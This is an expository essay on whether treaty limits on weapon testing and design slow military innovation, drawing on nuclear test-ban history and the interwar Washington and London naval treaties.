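# Treaty limits on weapon design and testing as brakes on innovation

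## Limits on quality, limits on number, and the pace of weapon innovation

Arms control treaties restrict weapons by number, by quality, or by both. A numerical limit restricts how many weapons, launchers or total tons a state may hold. Two rivals capped at 700 missiles each, for example, can still replace every old missile with a better one. A qualitative limit restricts what a weapon may be or do, or how a state may develop it. A ban on testing new missiles is one example, and it still lets states build as many of the old ones as they can afford. Since 1899 states have agreed to qualitative limits on weapons as different as balloons, battleships and nuclear warheads. Whether such limits slow weapon innovation or only move it somewhere else remains in dispute.

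New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers. *How to control?*, from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, compares it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which restricted weapons by their properties, banning US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START expired in February 2026. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI noted that it was the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arms. A qualitative restraint remains in the worldwide pause in nuclear test explosions, which the Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* identifies as the one meaningful constraint still in place.

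A limit on numbers alone can fail to stop weapons from improving. The earlier SALT I agreement of 1972 capped the number of strategic missile launchers held by the United States and the Soviet Union. Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, calls it a notable failure because missile accuracy kept improving under the cap and single missiles came to carry several warheads. Americans then began to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles, even though the number of launchers had stayed within the agreed limits.

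### Where each limit acts in the development cycle

A weapon's development cycle runs from concept through design, testing and certification (the official judgement that it works and is safe) to production and deployment. Governments usually start negotiating late in this cycle. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, most agreements came only after the weapons were already in service, because states dislike giving up a technology that might still bring them an advantage. Rules that act before production are called preventive arms control. The Consortium thinks only one such agreement is left, the Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space. This is a strict count, since Krause also lists the treaty on biological weapons as a ban on development.

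Hardly any treaty limits apply to research. Krause judged it "virtually impossible" to restrict what scientists study, how much a state spends on their research, or the military use of technology that also has civilian uses.

A treaty can set a design ceiling, which caps a measurable property such as a ship's tonnage or a gun's calibre. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known example. A ceiling constrains designers from the design stage, years before anyone could measure the finished ship, but leaves them free to choose any design within the limit. Soviet negotiators worried about this freedom during the talks on conventional forces in Europe. They feared that NATO might take an armoured vehicle at the top of its weight class, add reactive armour and a bigger gun, and end up with a new tank under another name.

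Test bans and moratoria apply at the next stage. A test ban is an agreement not to carry out some or all tests of a kind of weapon. A moratorium is a pause in testing that one or more states declare and can end without breaking a treaty. Both stop the same explosions or flights while they last, but a weapons laboratory under a moratorium has good reason to keep its test site and crews ready because the pause may end. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has never entered into force, so much of the restraint it was meant to provide comes from national moratoria. Krause considered limits on testing more feasible than limits on research because they would affect only prototypes and components, not basic science.

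A new-type limit takes effect even later, between testing and deployment. It lets a state keep or modify its existing models but restricts the introduction of new ones, as the SALT II treaty of 1979 did for intercontinental missiles. One analyst whom Krause quotes thought this was the most likely point for control, after the first tests and before large-scale production. By then each side knows roughly what the weapon can do, and neither has built hundreds of them yet. But it is hard to tell a modified weapon from a new one. Krause wrote that most limits on modernization pose extreme verification problems, especially when a state refits old aircraft or vehicles with new equipment.

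Numerical limits take effect at deployment, the end of the weapon development cycle. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for instance, capped tanks and combat aircraft but allowed states to replace them one for one with better models.

### Slowing, capping and redirecting

Innovation tempo is how fast a state fields weapons that differ militarily from those it had before. A hundred more copies of an existing missile do not raise it, and neither does an invention that stays in the laboratory. The tempo can vary widely. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) observed that a sailing warship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from one of 1650. France then made two fundamental changes within a decade, launching a steam-driven ship of the line in 1850 and an ironclad in 1859.

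A treaty can slow a line of development, so that the same weapon arrives later. It can also cap the size of ships or warheads, or redirect effort as money and talent move from the limited weapon to one the treaty does not cover. Each of these effects needs separate evidence. If no navy builds a battleship above the agreed tonnage, the cap has held, but designers may be changing engines, armour and gunnery as fast as before.

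Huntington argued that arms agreements seldom disarm anyone. They normally "exclude certain specified areas from the competition" and so redirect it into others. Numerical limits do this too. Krause warned that the European caps on tanks and aircraft might push research towards stealth aircraft, "smart" missiles and other technologies that the treaty did not cover. A state's overall pace of weapon innovation can therefore stay level, or even rise, while development of one type of weapon stops.

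### Huntington's case for qualitative races

Huntington argued that holding back innovation could make war more likely. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state can compete quantitatively, by enlarging its existing forces, or qualitatively, by replacing them with new and more effective ones. Most races involve some of both. He held that the more quantitative a race is, the more likely it is to end in war.

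Huntington compared a quantitative arms race to a marathon. The state with more resources and determination pulls ahead, and a rival about to fall behind for good may prefer to fight while it still can. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, because every new weapon devalues the stock of old ones. France could not match Britain's fleet of sailing ships, yet by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with nineteen ironclads to thirteen. Britain's introduction of the *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship, had a similar effect. Britain led Germany by 63 to 26 in older battleships, but by only twelve to nine in Dreadnoughts authorized by 1908.

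Huntington found almost no support in recent experience for the worry that one side will win the arms race through a single breakthrough. Separate teams working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. A new weapon also takes years to go from design to quantity production, and in that time the rival learns of it and starts its own programme. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after.

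His other reason was the burden at home. A quantitative race draws ever more money and men out of civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to the enemy to justify the sacrifice. In a qualitative race, new weapons compete mainly with old ones for the same budget, so the main decision is how soon to adopt them rather than how much to spend. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden ships, and it fell again in the five years around the introduction of the *Dreadnought*. The saving depends on scrapping the old weapons.

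Huntington concluded that an agreement limiting numbers pushes competition towards quality, which he thought safer, while an agreement limiting innovation pushes it back towards numbers. He wrote that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if it set off a race in bombers and bases.

The historical record gives only modest support to the idea that quantitative arms races are more likely than qualitative ones to end in war. Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own day. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors labelled each race as quantitative, qualitative or mixed, drawing on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks and others. They labelled four of the five races that ended in war as quantitative and the fifth as mixed. But two other quantitative races gradually ended without war, and the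 list contains hardly any purely qualitative races for comparison. The editors also knew how each race had ended when they chose the labels.

Carrying the argument from ironclads to missiles raises a deeper problem, because one side may gain by shooting first even when forces are equal. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, used a mathematical model of a missile war between two nuclear states and came close to reversing Huntington's conclusion. In their analysis, a qualitative race can promote crisis instability, in which a state in a crisis has reason to strike before it is struck. By contrast, they argue, the build-up of numbers in the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war and protected against the effects of qualitative improvements. The intuition is that a state with a great many missiles will still have enough to retaliate after an attack,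 even if the attacker's missiles have become more accurate. The American alarm under SALT I fits this model better than it fits Huntington's argument.

Dan Smith, in the 2025 SIPRI yearbook, expects the next nuclear arms race to be more qualitative than the last and its risks to be more serious. Much of it will depend on capabilities in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans, where it is hard to tell who is ahead. Quantum sensors, for example, might one day find the missile submarines that states now treat as invulnerable. Smith concludes that arms control's old, largely numerical formulas will no longer be enough. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser instead classifies races by whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If it is, arming is sound policy even at some risk of war. The danger comes from build-ups that do not suit the circumstances,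 so the same new missile could be prudent or reckless depending on when a state builds it.

Even people who fear qualitative races have doubted that governments can restrain them. Lewis (1990), in *The Qualitative Arms Race*, describes weapons innovation as a virtually autonomous process that "seems to defy political control". Bruvold and Lakoff (1990), in *Controlling the Qualitative Arms Race*, disagree. They review the usual explanations of why states buy weapons, including fear of rivals, bureaucratic interest, economic pressure and the momentum of technology, and find that none of them rules out an agreement. They argue that politics comes first and that governments with enough political will can control even this race. Krause concedes to the sceptics that scientists, armed services and arms firms push innovation from within. But governments pay for this work and can stop it. The sceptics'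 point is strongest against controls on research. Tests are easier to stop, because a government needs only to withhold permission for a particular explosion or flight.

### The weapons nobody built

To know how much a treaty slowed innovation, one would have to compare the weapons states built under it with those they would have built without it, which nobody can observe. The effect is even harder to judge because states choose which limits to accept. In 1936 the United States readily agreed to a six-year pause in building 10,000-ton cruisers. Huntington points out that it already had under way every such cruiser that an earlier treaty allowed. He also attributes part of the success of the Washington treaty to a strong feeling in the United States that the battleship was past its peak. A limit that requires little sacrifice is easy to keep, and perfect compliance with it may mean that it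 changed nothing. Unilateral restraint is also hard to interpret, since the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium observes that it is often unclear whether a state held back for the sake of arms control or because of technical or financial trouble.

Other causes also tend to coincide with a treaty. Soviet factories built 3,500 tanks in 1988, and in 1991 Krause reported an expected output of 800 for that year. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe dates from 1990, but by 1991 the Soviet state was collapsing, and the production figures alone are not enough to separate the treaty's effect from that of the collapse.

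Several kinds of indirect evidence can narrow the uncertainty. Programme histories are the most direct, since they can show a designer cutting tonnage or a laboratory dropping a warhead and giving the treaty as the reason. But they are lopsided, because historians have few Soviet documents, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes. States also often use negotiations to compete, so their public explanations deserve some suspicion. Counts of tests before and after a ban measure activity, but designers may learn more from one well-instrumented test than from several crude ones. The time from concept to deployment measures the pace of innovation more closely, and it is most useful where a similar weapon outside the treaty can serve as a comparison.

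Evidence also comes from what states did after a limit ended. If they quickly put existing designs into production, the limit had probably been holding something back. If they did not, they may not have wanted the weapon, or the people who knew how to build it may have retired. This evidence has its own bias, because limits often end when relations are already getting worse. Huntington dates the collapse of the Washington naval balance to 1934, when the groups that had taken control of Japan refused to accept inferiority any longer. The warships that followed were therefore a result of the ambitions that ended the treaty as well as of its end.

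## Why testing can set the pace of weapon development

Supporters of test limits argue that engineers need tests to finalise a new design. Each test takes time to prepare and analyse, and its results shape the next. Supporters also argue that armed forces will not rely on an untested weapon. They conclude that a state that carries out fewer tests will field new weapons more slowly or settle for less ambitious ones. Most of the evidence on this argument comes from nuclear warheads, because nuclear explosions are rare enough to count.

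### What tests are for

The physicist Richard Garwin (1997), in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, listed a dozen reasons states have set off nuclear explosions, from basic physics to the two bombings of 1945. Five matter most here. A proof-of-concept test shows whether a new idea works. Development tests refine a particular model. A production test checks that factory-built weapons perform as designed, which helps officials certify them. Effects tests expose ships, electronics and other equipment to an explosion. Safety tests check that an accident will not set off a nuclear explosion.

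A new warhead mainly has to wait for tests of its concept, development and production. The physicist Zia Mian, in *A step toward what?*, reports that 890 of the 1,026 US nuclear tests concerned weapon design and development. Tests of a weapon's effects could teach designers nothing new. In 1946 the US Navy set off atomic bombs near its own ships at Bikini Atoll, hoping to rebut the claim that such bombs had made fleets obsolete. Norris Bradbury, who then ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said the operation "told us nothing new about atomic bombs".

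Governments have also tested for political reasons. According to Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, every nuclear power except the United States carried out its first test as much to announce its bomb as to check the design. Richard Moore, working from British archives, similarly concludes that Britain decided to resume testing in 1961–62 mainly to support the United States. Ministers found it convenient to present the tests as a technical necessity, but neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for them. A limit that stops such tests may not delay any weapon.

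Tests also did little to keep old weapons working. Fetter found only one case in which a nuclear test revealed a problem in a stockpiled American warhead. In the other cases, engineers already suspected a problem and used a test to assess it.

### How many tests a new warhead needs

Garwin wrote that the United States typically used about six nuclear tests to develop each new warhead model, while France reportedly used about 22. Other estimates for the United States are similar. Fetter put the minimum at half a dozen. *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh 1993), a study for the US Navy, reports that the weapons physicist Ray Kidder expected a new design with a safer explosive to need five.

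The French figure may be higher because France had less experience. The Arms Control Association (2025) counts more than 2,056 nuclear tests worldwide, over half of them American. With so many test results, American designers could usually start from a design similar to the new one, while the French had to learn more each time.

The French and American averages may also include different kinds of tests. At six tests per model, 890 American design tests would cover nearly 150 models, far more than the country ever deployed. Many of those tests must have explored general ideas or supported weapons that the government later dropped. If the French average includes such tests and the American one leaves them out, the real gap is much smaller than it looks.

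Experience also affected what designers learned from tests. Marsh notes that new American primaries, the fission stages of thermonuclear weapons, performed excellently in their first tests. These tests mostly confirmed predictions. But the designers were drawing on hundreds of earlier explosions, a record that a state starting its programme would lack. A test limit should therefore hold back a state new to weapon design more than an experienced one, provided both want equally advanced weapons.

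The Arms Control Association's *The Risks of Further Nuclear Testing in South Asia* calls it a puzzle that India and Pakistan seemed content with five or six tests each, although both wanted convincing nuclear deterrents. France averaged more tests than that for each warhead model it developed. Perhaps India and Pakistan were satisfied with simpler warheads, or could learn enough from published science and laboratory work.

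A new weapon also does not always need a new warhead. Nearly every American nuclear weapon system received a custom-designed one, but Fetter argues that this was rarely necessary. The MX missile, for example, could have carried warheads developed for the older Minuteman III. He argues that careful packaging would fit an existing warhead to a new missile. Longer-range submarine missiles made the submarines more likely to survive an attack and required no nuclear tests. Nuclear testing is therefore much more of a bottleneck for new warheads than for the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them.

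### From tests to years

Simple arithmetic shows how much delay a limit could cause. Let D be the design time, n the number of tests, c the time per test (including preparation and analysis) and P the production time. The total time T from the start of design to deployment is

T = D + n·c + P

In a hypothetical weapon program, design takes four years, six warhead tests take four months each, and production takes another four years, for a total of ten years. Under a quota of one test a year, the same tests take six years instead of two, which makes testing the longest stage and raises the total to 14 years.

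The delay depends heavily on how many tests a programme needs. A programme that needs 22 tests, the reported French average, would take about 15 years without the quota and 30 years with it. Two six-test programmes sharing the quota equally would each get one test every two years and take 20 years.

A quota has no effect if it is looser than the pace at which a laboratory would test anyway. In 1992 the US Congress set a testing quota to follow a nine-month moratorium. According to Marsh, the law allowed up to five tests a year and 15 in all until September 1996, mainly to add safety features to existing warheads. The six-test programme in the illustration runs only three tests a year, so the annual limit would not delay it. The total of 15 would be the tighter limit, since it is enough for only two such programmes. It would also have been enough to fit a safer explosive to the warheads of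 three missile types, which Kidder estimated would take 11 to 13 tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium, and the United States never used the quota.

The formula assumes that each test result feeds into the next design, but real programmes do not always work this way. Pakistan carried out all six of its tests on two days in May 1998, five of them on the first day, which left no time to redesign anything in between. A laboratory that tests in batches needs less time but learns less from each explosion. A quota of one test a year would prevent such batches, so it would delay this laboratory more than one that already tested step by step.

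Stages can also overlap, with some development continuing after production starts. Fetter reports that two-thirds of the problems found in stockpiled American warheads were design errors, and that engineers found and fixed all of these within four years of first production. When production begins before the last test, a quota causes less delay than the formula suggests.

The formula is least accurate for a complete ban. Setting n to zero in the illustration gives eight years, which wrongly implies that a ban would speed up development. Designers who cannot test spend longer on calculations and laboratory experiments, which increases D. Mian notes that in 2013 the British government estimated that a new missile warhead would take 17 years without nuclear tests, even if it used a fairly well-understood concept.

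### Weapons that nobody tested

The first nuclear weapon used in war is the strongest counterexample to the view that weapons need tests and that armed forces insist on them. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a simple gun-type uranium device, and the United States had never tested one. The July 1945 test in New Mexico was of a plutonium bomb with a different, less certain design. Mian cites a report from June 1945, before any nuclear test, in which a group of Manhattan Project scientists urged the government to demonstrate the uranium bomb to foreign representatives on a desert or barren island, without raising the possibility of failure.

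South Africa went further and built a whole arsenal without a nuclear test, completing six gun-type weapons between 1979 and 1989 and later dismantling them. Its engineers experimented with computer calculations, scale models and flight trials, none of which involved a chain reaction. Each experiment could inform the next, but a limit on nuclear explosions would not have slowed any of them.

Other states came close to the same position. Fetter cites reports that Sweden designed a bomb in the 1950s and had high confidence in it without a test, and that Israel developed advanced weapons without any known test. Pakistan's air force decided in 1995 that an F-16 fighter could drop the country's bomb, which Pakistan did not test until 1998.

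These cases show that a state can build a nuclear weapon without a nuclear test, but a state that does not test has to settle for a less ambitious design. In 1949 a committee of leading American scientists warned that a hydrogen bomb might need many tests, and the programme that followed did need many. Mian doubts that the CTBT constrains anyone much, but even he thinks that a world without a single nuclear test would probably have had no thermonuclear weapons. Testing also made weapons smaller and lighter.

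The need for testing also depends on the size of the arsenal. Marsh argued that few countries would invest in a militarily significant arsenal without a test, and South Africa's six bombs were too small an arsenal to be much of a counterexample. Garwin accepted that a state could build untested weapons of the more demanding implosion type, the kind tested in New Mexico, but he thought that "real organizations of real people" would have little confidence in a stockpile of them. 38 North's *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* (2019) similarly argues that both the designers and the users of missiles need extensive flight tests to be confident in them.

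Garwin's point is about confidence, which Fetter separates from reliability. Reliability is how often a weapon would work, and confidence is how strongly the people responsible for it believe that it would. Either can change without the other. The US Air Force command responsible for bombers and long-range missiles has faced this problem with weapons it has too few of to keep using up in tests. Its staff write in Air University's *How to Derive Confidence in Reliability in Low-Density Critical Assets* that stopping live tests does not change reliability. They have so far relied on a new test result about once a year, and they ask how to express the loss of confidence as years pass without one.

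Fetter suggests that when testing stops, scientists may grow more confident in their theories because no experiment can prove them wrong, especially if the colleagues who most value experiments leave. In that case, a test limit would restrain new designs less, and more of the weapons in service might fail. The demand for tests comes partly from the habits of particular organisations, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting bottleneck than a technical need would be.

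### Whose innovation would slow more

Opponents of test limits have sometimes expected them to slow innovation well beyond weapons. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic weapons that would have barred flight tests of new or modified missiles. *Chasing gravity's rainbow*, by Wilkes, reports that the American space agency NASA worried this would hold back booster rockets and the launching of several satellites at once. Wilkes cites Hussain (1981), *The future of arms control*, a study of weapons test restrictions for London's International Institute for Strategic Studies. NASA was worried even though the proposal allowed space launches as long as observers could watch them, which suggests that space rocketry and missile development were closely connected. That connection could also have weakened the freeze, because launching several satellites was, as Wilkes notes,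 closely related to putting several warheads on one missile.

The effect of a limit also depends on who initiates new weapons. Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), compared American and Soviet decisions on nuclear weapons, using memoirs, declassified intelligence and Soviet scientific documents. He found that American innovation began with researchers and military officials, who proposed an idea and then sought support higher up, while Soviet innovation began with top leaders responding to developments abroad.

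Evangelista's finding suggests that a limit binding both sides would slow the American system more directly than the Soviet one. American laboratories need early results to win sponsors, and a proof-of-concept test is persuasive. Marsh links the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon from the Livermore laboratory powered by a nuclear explosion, to the start of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Garwin judged that states could not develop such a radically new design under a complete test ban. Soviet leaders could give a weapon they had already chosen whatever tests the quota allowed. They might also need fewer tests, because an American success had shown that the idea worked. The first Soviet bomb, for example, was of the same plutonium type as the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico, and its designers had help from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

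A limit on American tests alone might have slowed both countries somewhat, because Soviet leaders would have had fewer American weapons to respond to. Mian cites a Soviet insider's account in which American hydrogen-bomb tests drove the Soviet programme forward. A limit on Soviet tests alone, by contrast, would have done little to slow the United States.

The American hydrogen bomb fits Evangelista's pattern less well. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the government's scientific advisers recommended against building the bomb, but the government went ahead. When leaders in Washington want a weapon that badly, they can give it priority for a limited number of tests, as leaders in Moscow could. The quota would then mainly restrict the laboratories' other ideas.

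## Ceilings on ship size and gun calibre, 1922–1936

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930 and 1936) limited the size of warships and the calibre of their guns. They did not restrict testing, so navies could try out any gun, engine or aircraft they liked. Designers worked under these ceilings for about fifteen years, long enough to show how navies adapt to such limits.

Battleships grew quickly before 1922. The United States completed the 20,000-ton *Delaware* in 1910 and the 32,600-ton *Maryland* in 1921, and was building still larger ships. John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) compares twelve ships of the American programme with Britain's 41,200-ton *Hood*. Britain was planning 48,000-ton battle cruisers in reply, and Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers. Battle cruisers were faster than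 battleships and usually had less armour. Both counted as capital ships under the treaties. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that everyone stop building capital ships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty the following February.

### What the treaties allowed

The table gives the ceilings for a single ship. The Washington ceilings come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Those for the two London treaties come from the texts in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

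| Type of ship | Washington 1922 | London 1930 | London 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Unchanged | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if a Washington power stayed out) |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (up to two of 33,000), 8-inch guns | Unchanged, but 6.1-inch guns for carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, with separate allowances for guns above and below 6.1 inches | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
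| Submarines | No separate ceiling | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The Washington treaty also limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships. Britain and the United States could eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No signatory could lay down a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921, apart from two for Britain and a few replacements for France and Italy. After this building holiday, a navy could normally replace a capital ship only when it was 20 years old.

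The treaty also restricted the rebuilding of old ships, which navies might have used to get round the building holiday. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, as deck armour or as bulges along the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. It could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns, although France and Italy had some leeway. The treaty also barred shipyards in the five countries from building warships above its size limits for any other country.

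All these weights are in standard displacement, the weight of a ship manned, armed and ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, explains this definition as a compromise. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. Leaving fuel out reduced this handicap but did not remove it, because a long-range ship still needs larger tanks and a larger hull to hold them.

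The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, the medium-sized ships that scouted for a fleet and protected trade. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on one. Britain wanted 70 cruisers for its empire and hoped to keep most of them small and cheap, while the Americans wanted a total too low for so many ships. The London treaty of 1930 settled the dispute by dividing cruisers according to their guns. The United States could have 18 with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The treaty limited cruisers with smaller guns by total tonnage, with 192,200 tons for Britain, 143,500 for the United States and 100,450 for Japan. France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty. All five powers extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936, again with exceptions for France and Italy.

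Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 after failing to win parity with Britain and the United States. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that set no tonnage totals. It mainly set ceilings and required an exchange of information, under which each navy had to give the others four months' notice of a new ship's size, speed and armament before laying the keel. The treaty also barred new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons until 1943. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), the aim was to stop navies from building large cruisers and calling them capital ships.

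Britain had proposed the lower gun limit for battleships because it doubted that a 35,000-ton ship could combine 16-inch guns with enough armour and speed. But a navy that accepted 14-inch guns risked meeting an enemy with bigger ones, so the treaty returned the limit to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. Japan refused. This put Britain at a disadvantage because it had started building first. It had already laid down its first two *King George V* class battleships with 14-inch guns, and it kept to that design. The Americans had designed their *North Carolina* class to take turrets of either calibre, and they chose 16 inches.

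The 1936 treaty let its members exceed the ceilings if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

### Four kinds of evasion

None of the treaties provided for inspection, and governments reported the size of their own ships. Designers found four main ways, some of them entirely legal, to get more out of the limits than the negotiators had intended.

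| Method | Example | Declared tons | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the treaty's definitions | *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, US carriers | 33,000 | 36,000 |
| Building up to the ceiling | *Pensacola*, US cruiser | 10,000 | About 9,100 |
| Designing for a later upgrade | *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers | 8,500 | About 11,000 |
| False declaration | *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | About 41,000 |

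*Lexington* and *Saratoga* began as battle cruisers, which the treaty allowed the US Navy to convert into carriers instead of scrapping. The navy could not make them effective carriers within 33,000 tons, so it decided that the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships also applied to these conversions. Naval Gazing recounts that the navy officially listed them at 33,000 tons for almost their whole careers. The definition of standard displacement also allowed a navy, for example, to keep a ship's torpedo-protection compartments dry most of the time to avoid counting the liquid that would fill them in war.

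The 1922 treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons as carriers, so in 1929 Japan laid down a smaller carrier, *Ryūjō*, that would not count towards its total. The London treaty closed this gap a year later by counting carriers of any size.

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies built larger cruisers to match that limit. It was based on Britain's *Hawkins* class, which had 7.5-inch guns and was exceptionally big for its day. Most cruisers then in service were much smaller and had 6-inch guns. After 1922, a navy that ordered a 7,000-ton cruiser had to expect its rivals to order 10,000-ton ones with heavier guns. Until 1930, the treaty didn't cap total cruiser tonnage, so choosing smaller ships didn't entitle a navy to more of them. With battleship building suspended, 10,000-ton cruisers were also the most powerful new gun-armed ships that most navies could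 order. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes the result as a competition in "treaty cruisers" of the maximum size. *Pensacola*, the first American one, carried ten 8-inch guns. Its designers were so anxious about the limit that they made the ship about 900 tons lighter than necessary, and that weight could have gone into its thin armour.

A limit on total tonnage makes large ships less attractive, because each one uses more of the allowance. Britain's allowance of 192,200 tons for light cruisers was enough for 27 ships of 7,000 tons but only 19 of 10,000. Britain therefore built ships of about 7,000 tons, such as *Orion*. But Japan and the United States each put fifteen guns of about 6 inches on much larger light cruisers, and Britain then built larger ones too.

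The Japanese ships in that contest were the *Mogami* class. Japan had used up its allowance of twelve 8-inch cruisers, so it gave these four ships 6.1-inch guns, the largest a light cruiser could carry. Measuring the guns in 1935 would have shown no violation, but Japan had planned from the start to be able to replace them. In 1939 and 1940, when the treaties no longer bound Japan, its navy fitted ten 8-inch guns to each ship.

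The ships' declared tonnage, however, was false. Japan counted the four ships against its light-cruiser allowance at 8,500 tons each, or 34,000 tons in total, when they displaced 11,000 tons each, or 44,000 in total. The difference was roughly the weight of another cruiser. Each ship also exceeded the 10,000-ton ceiling for a single cruiser.

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but in 1935 it agreed with Britain to respect the limits on ship design in return for the right to a navy 35 per cent as strong as Britain's. It then declared *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it about 6,000 tons heavier. Italy, which had signed the Washington treaty, exceeded the cruiser limit by more than 1,000 tons in each ship of its *Zara* class.

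Naval Gazing estimates that a navy might conceal excess weight of about 30 per cent by reporting a false draught (how deep a ship sits in the water), but that anything more would become increasingly obvious. *Bismarck* was about 17 per cent over its declared tonnage and the *Mogami* class about 29 per cent. A navy that cheated might therefore have a 12,000-ton cruiser where an honest rival had one of 10,000 tons. This was a real advantage, but Naval Gazing points out that the rival was still better off facing that ship than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns.

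### Inventing within a weight limit

A ship's standard displacement W is the sum of the weights of its parts:

W = hull + machinery + armour + guns + everything else

Without a ceiling, a designer who wants another 500 tons of armour can enlarge the hull and engines to carry it. With displacement fixed at 10,000 or 35,000 tons, the designer has to cut 500 tons elsewhere in the ship. A lighter engine then allows more armour, so a navy has reason to pay for engineering that would otherwise save it only a little money.

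Welding saved weight because it could join plates edge to edge, without the overlaps of a riveted hull. Germany welded much of the hull of its *Deutschland* class, which the Treaty of Versailles had limited to 10,000 tons, and Japan did the same with the *Mogami* class. Engineers also raised the pressure and temperature of steam to get more power from smaller machinery.

Designers also saved weight through the layout of the armour. Britain used its exemption from the building holiday to build the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney*, scaled-down versions of the large battle cruisers it had planned. Their designers put all nine 16-inch guns in three turrets ahead of the bridge, so that thick armour had to cover a shorter stretch of hull. In the late 1930s American designers fitted the machinery of the *South Dakota* class into a hull about 50 feet shorter than that of the *North Carolina* class,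 and used the weight saved for better protection. Naval Gazing rates the *South Dakota* class as the best of the treaty battleships.

Some ships designed to fit the limits were too weak or unstable. Japanese engineers found defects in *Mogami*'s welded hull and had to strengthen the class, which added back some of the weight they had saved. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan designed heavily armed torpedo boats just below that size. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934. The navy then had to correct the stability of many of its other ships.

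Engineers would have developed most of these techniques without the treaties. Welding and high-pressure steam were also useful in merchant ships and power stations, so navies would have adopted them eventually, but the ceilings gave them a reason to do so early. Part of this ingenuity, though, only made up for the fighting power lost to the tonnage limit, since the same methods would have produced a more powerful ship at 45,000 tons than at 35,000.

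### Carriers, aircraft and submarines

According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull argued during the SALT talks that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun warships had unexpectedly stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines. Bull thought something similar could happen if the Americans and Soviets dealt only with nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow 2022) draws the same general lesson as Huntington, that arms control usually redirects competition.

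Submarines seem to fit this pattern of redirection well. Britain tried to have them banned at Washington, but France led the opposition and the conference set no limit on their total tonnage. According to Pen & Sword, France and Japan took particular advantage of the gaps in the treaty to make up for having fewer capital ships. One French submarine had 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed on ships other than capital ships. The 1930 treaty let France keep it but set much lower ceilings for most new submarines.

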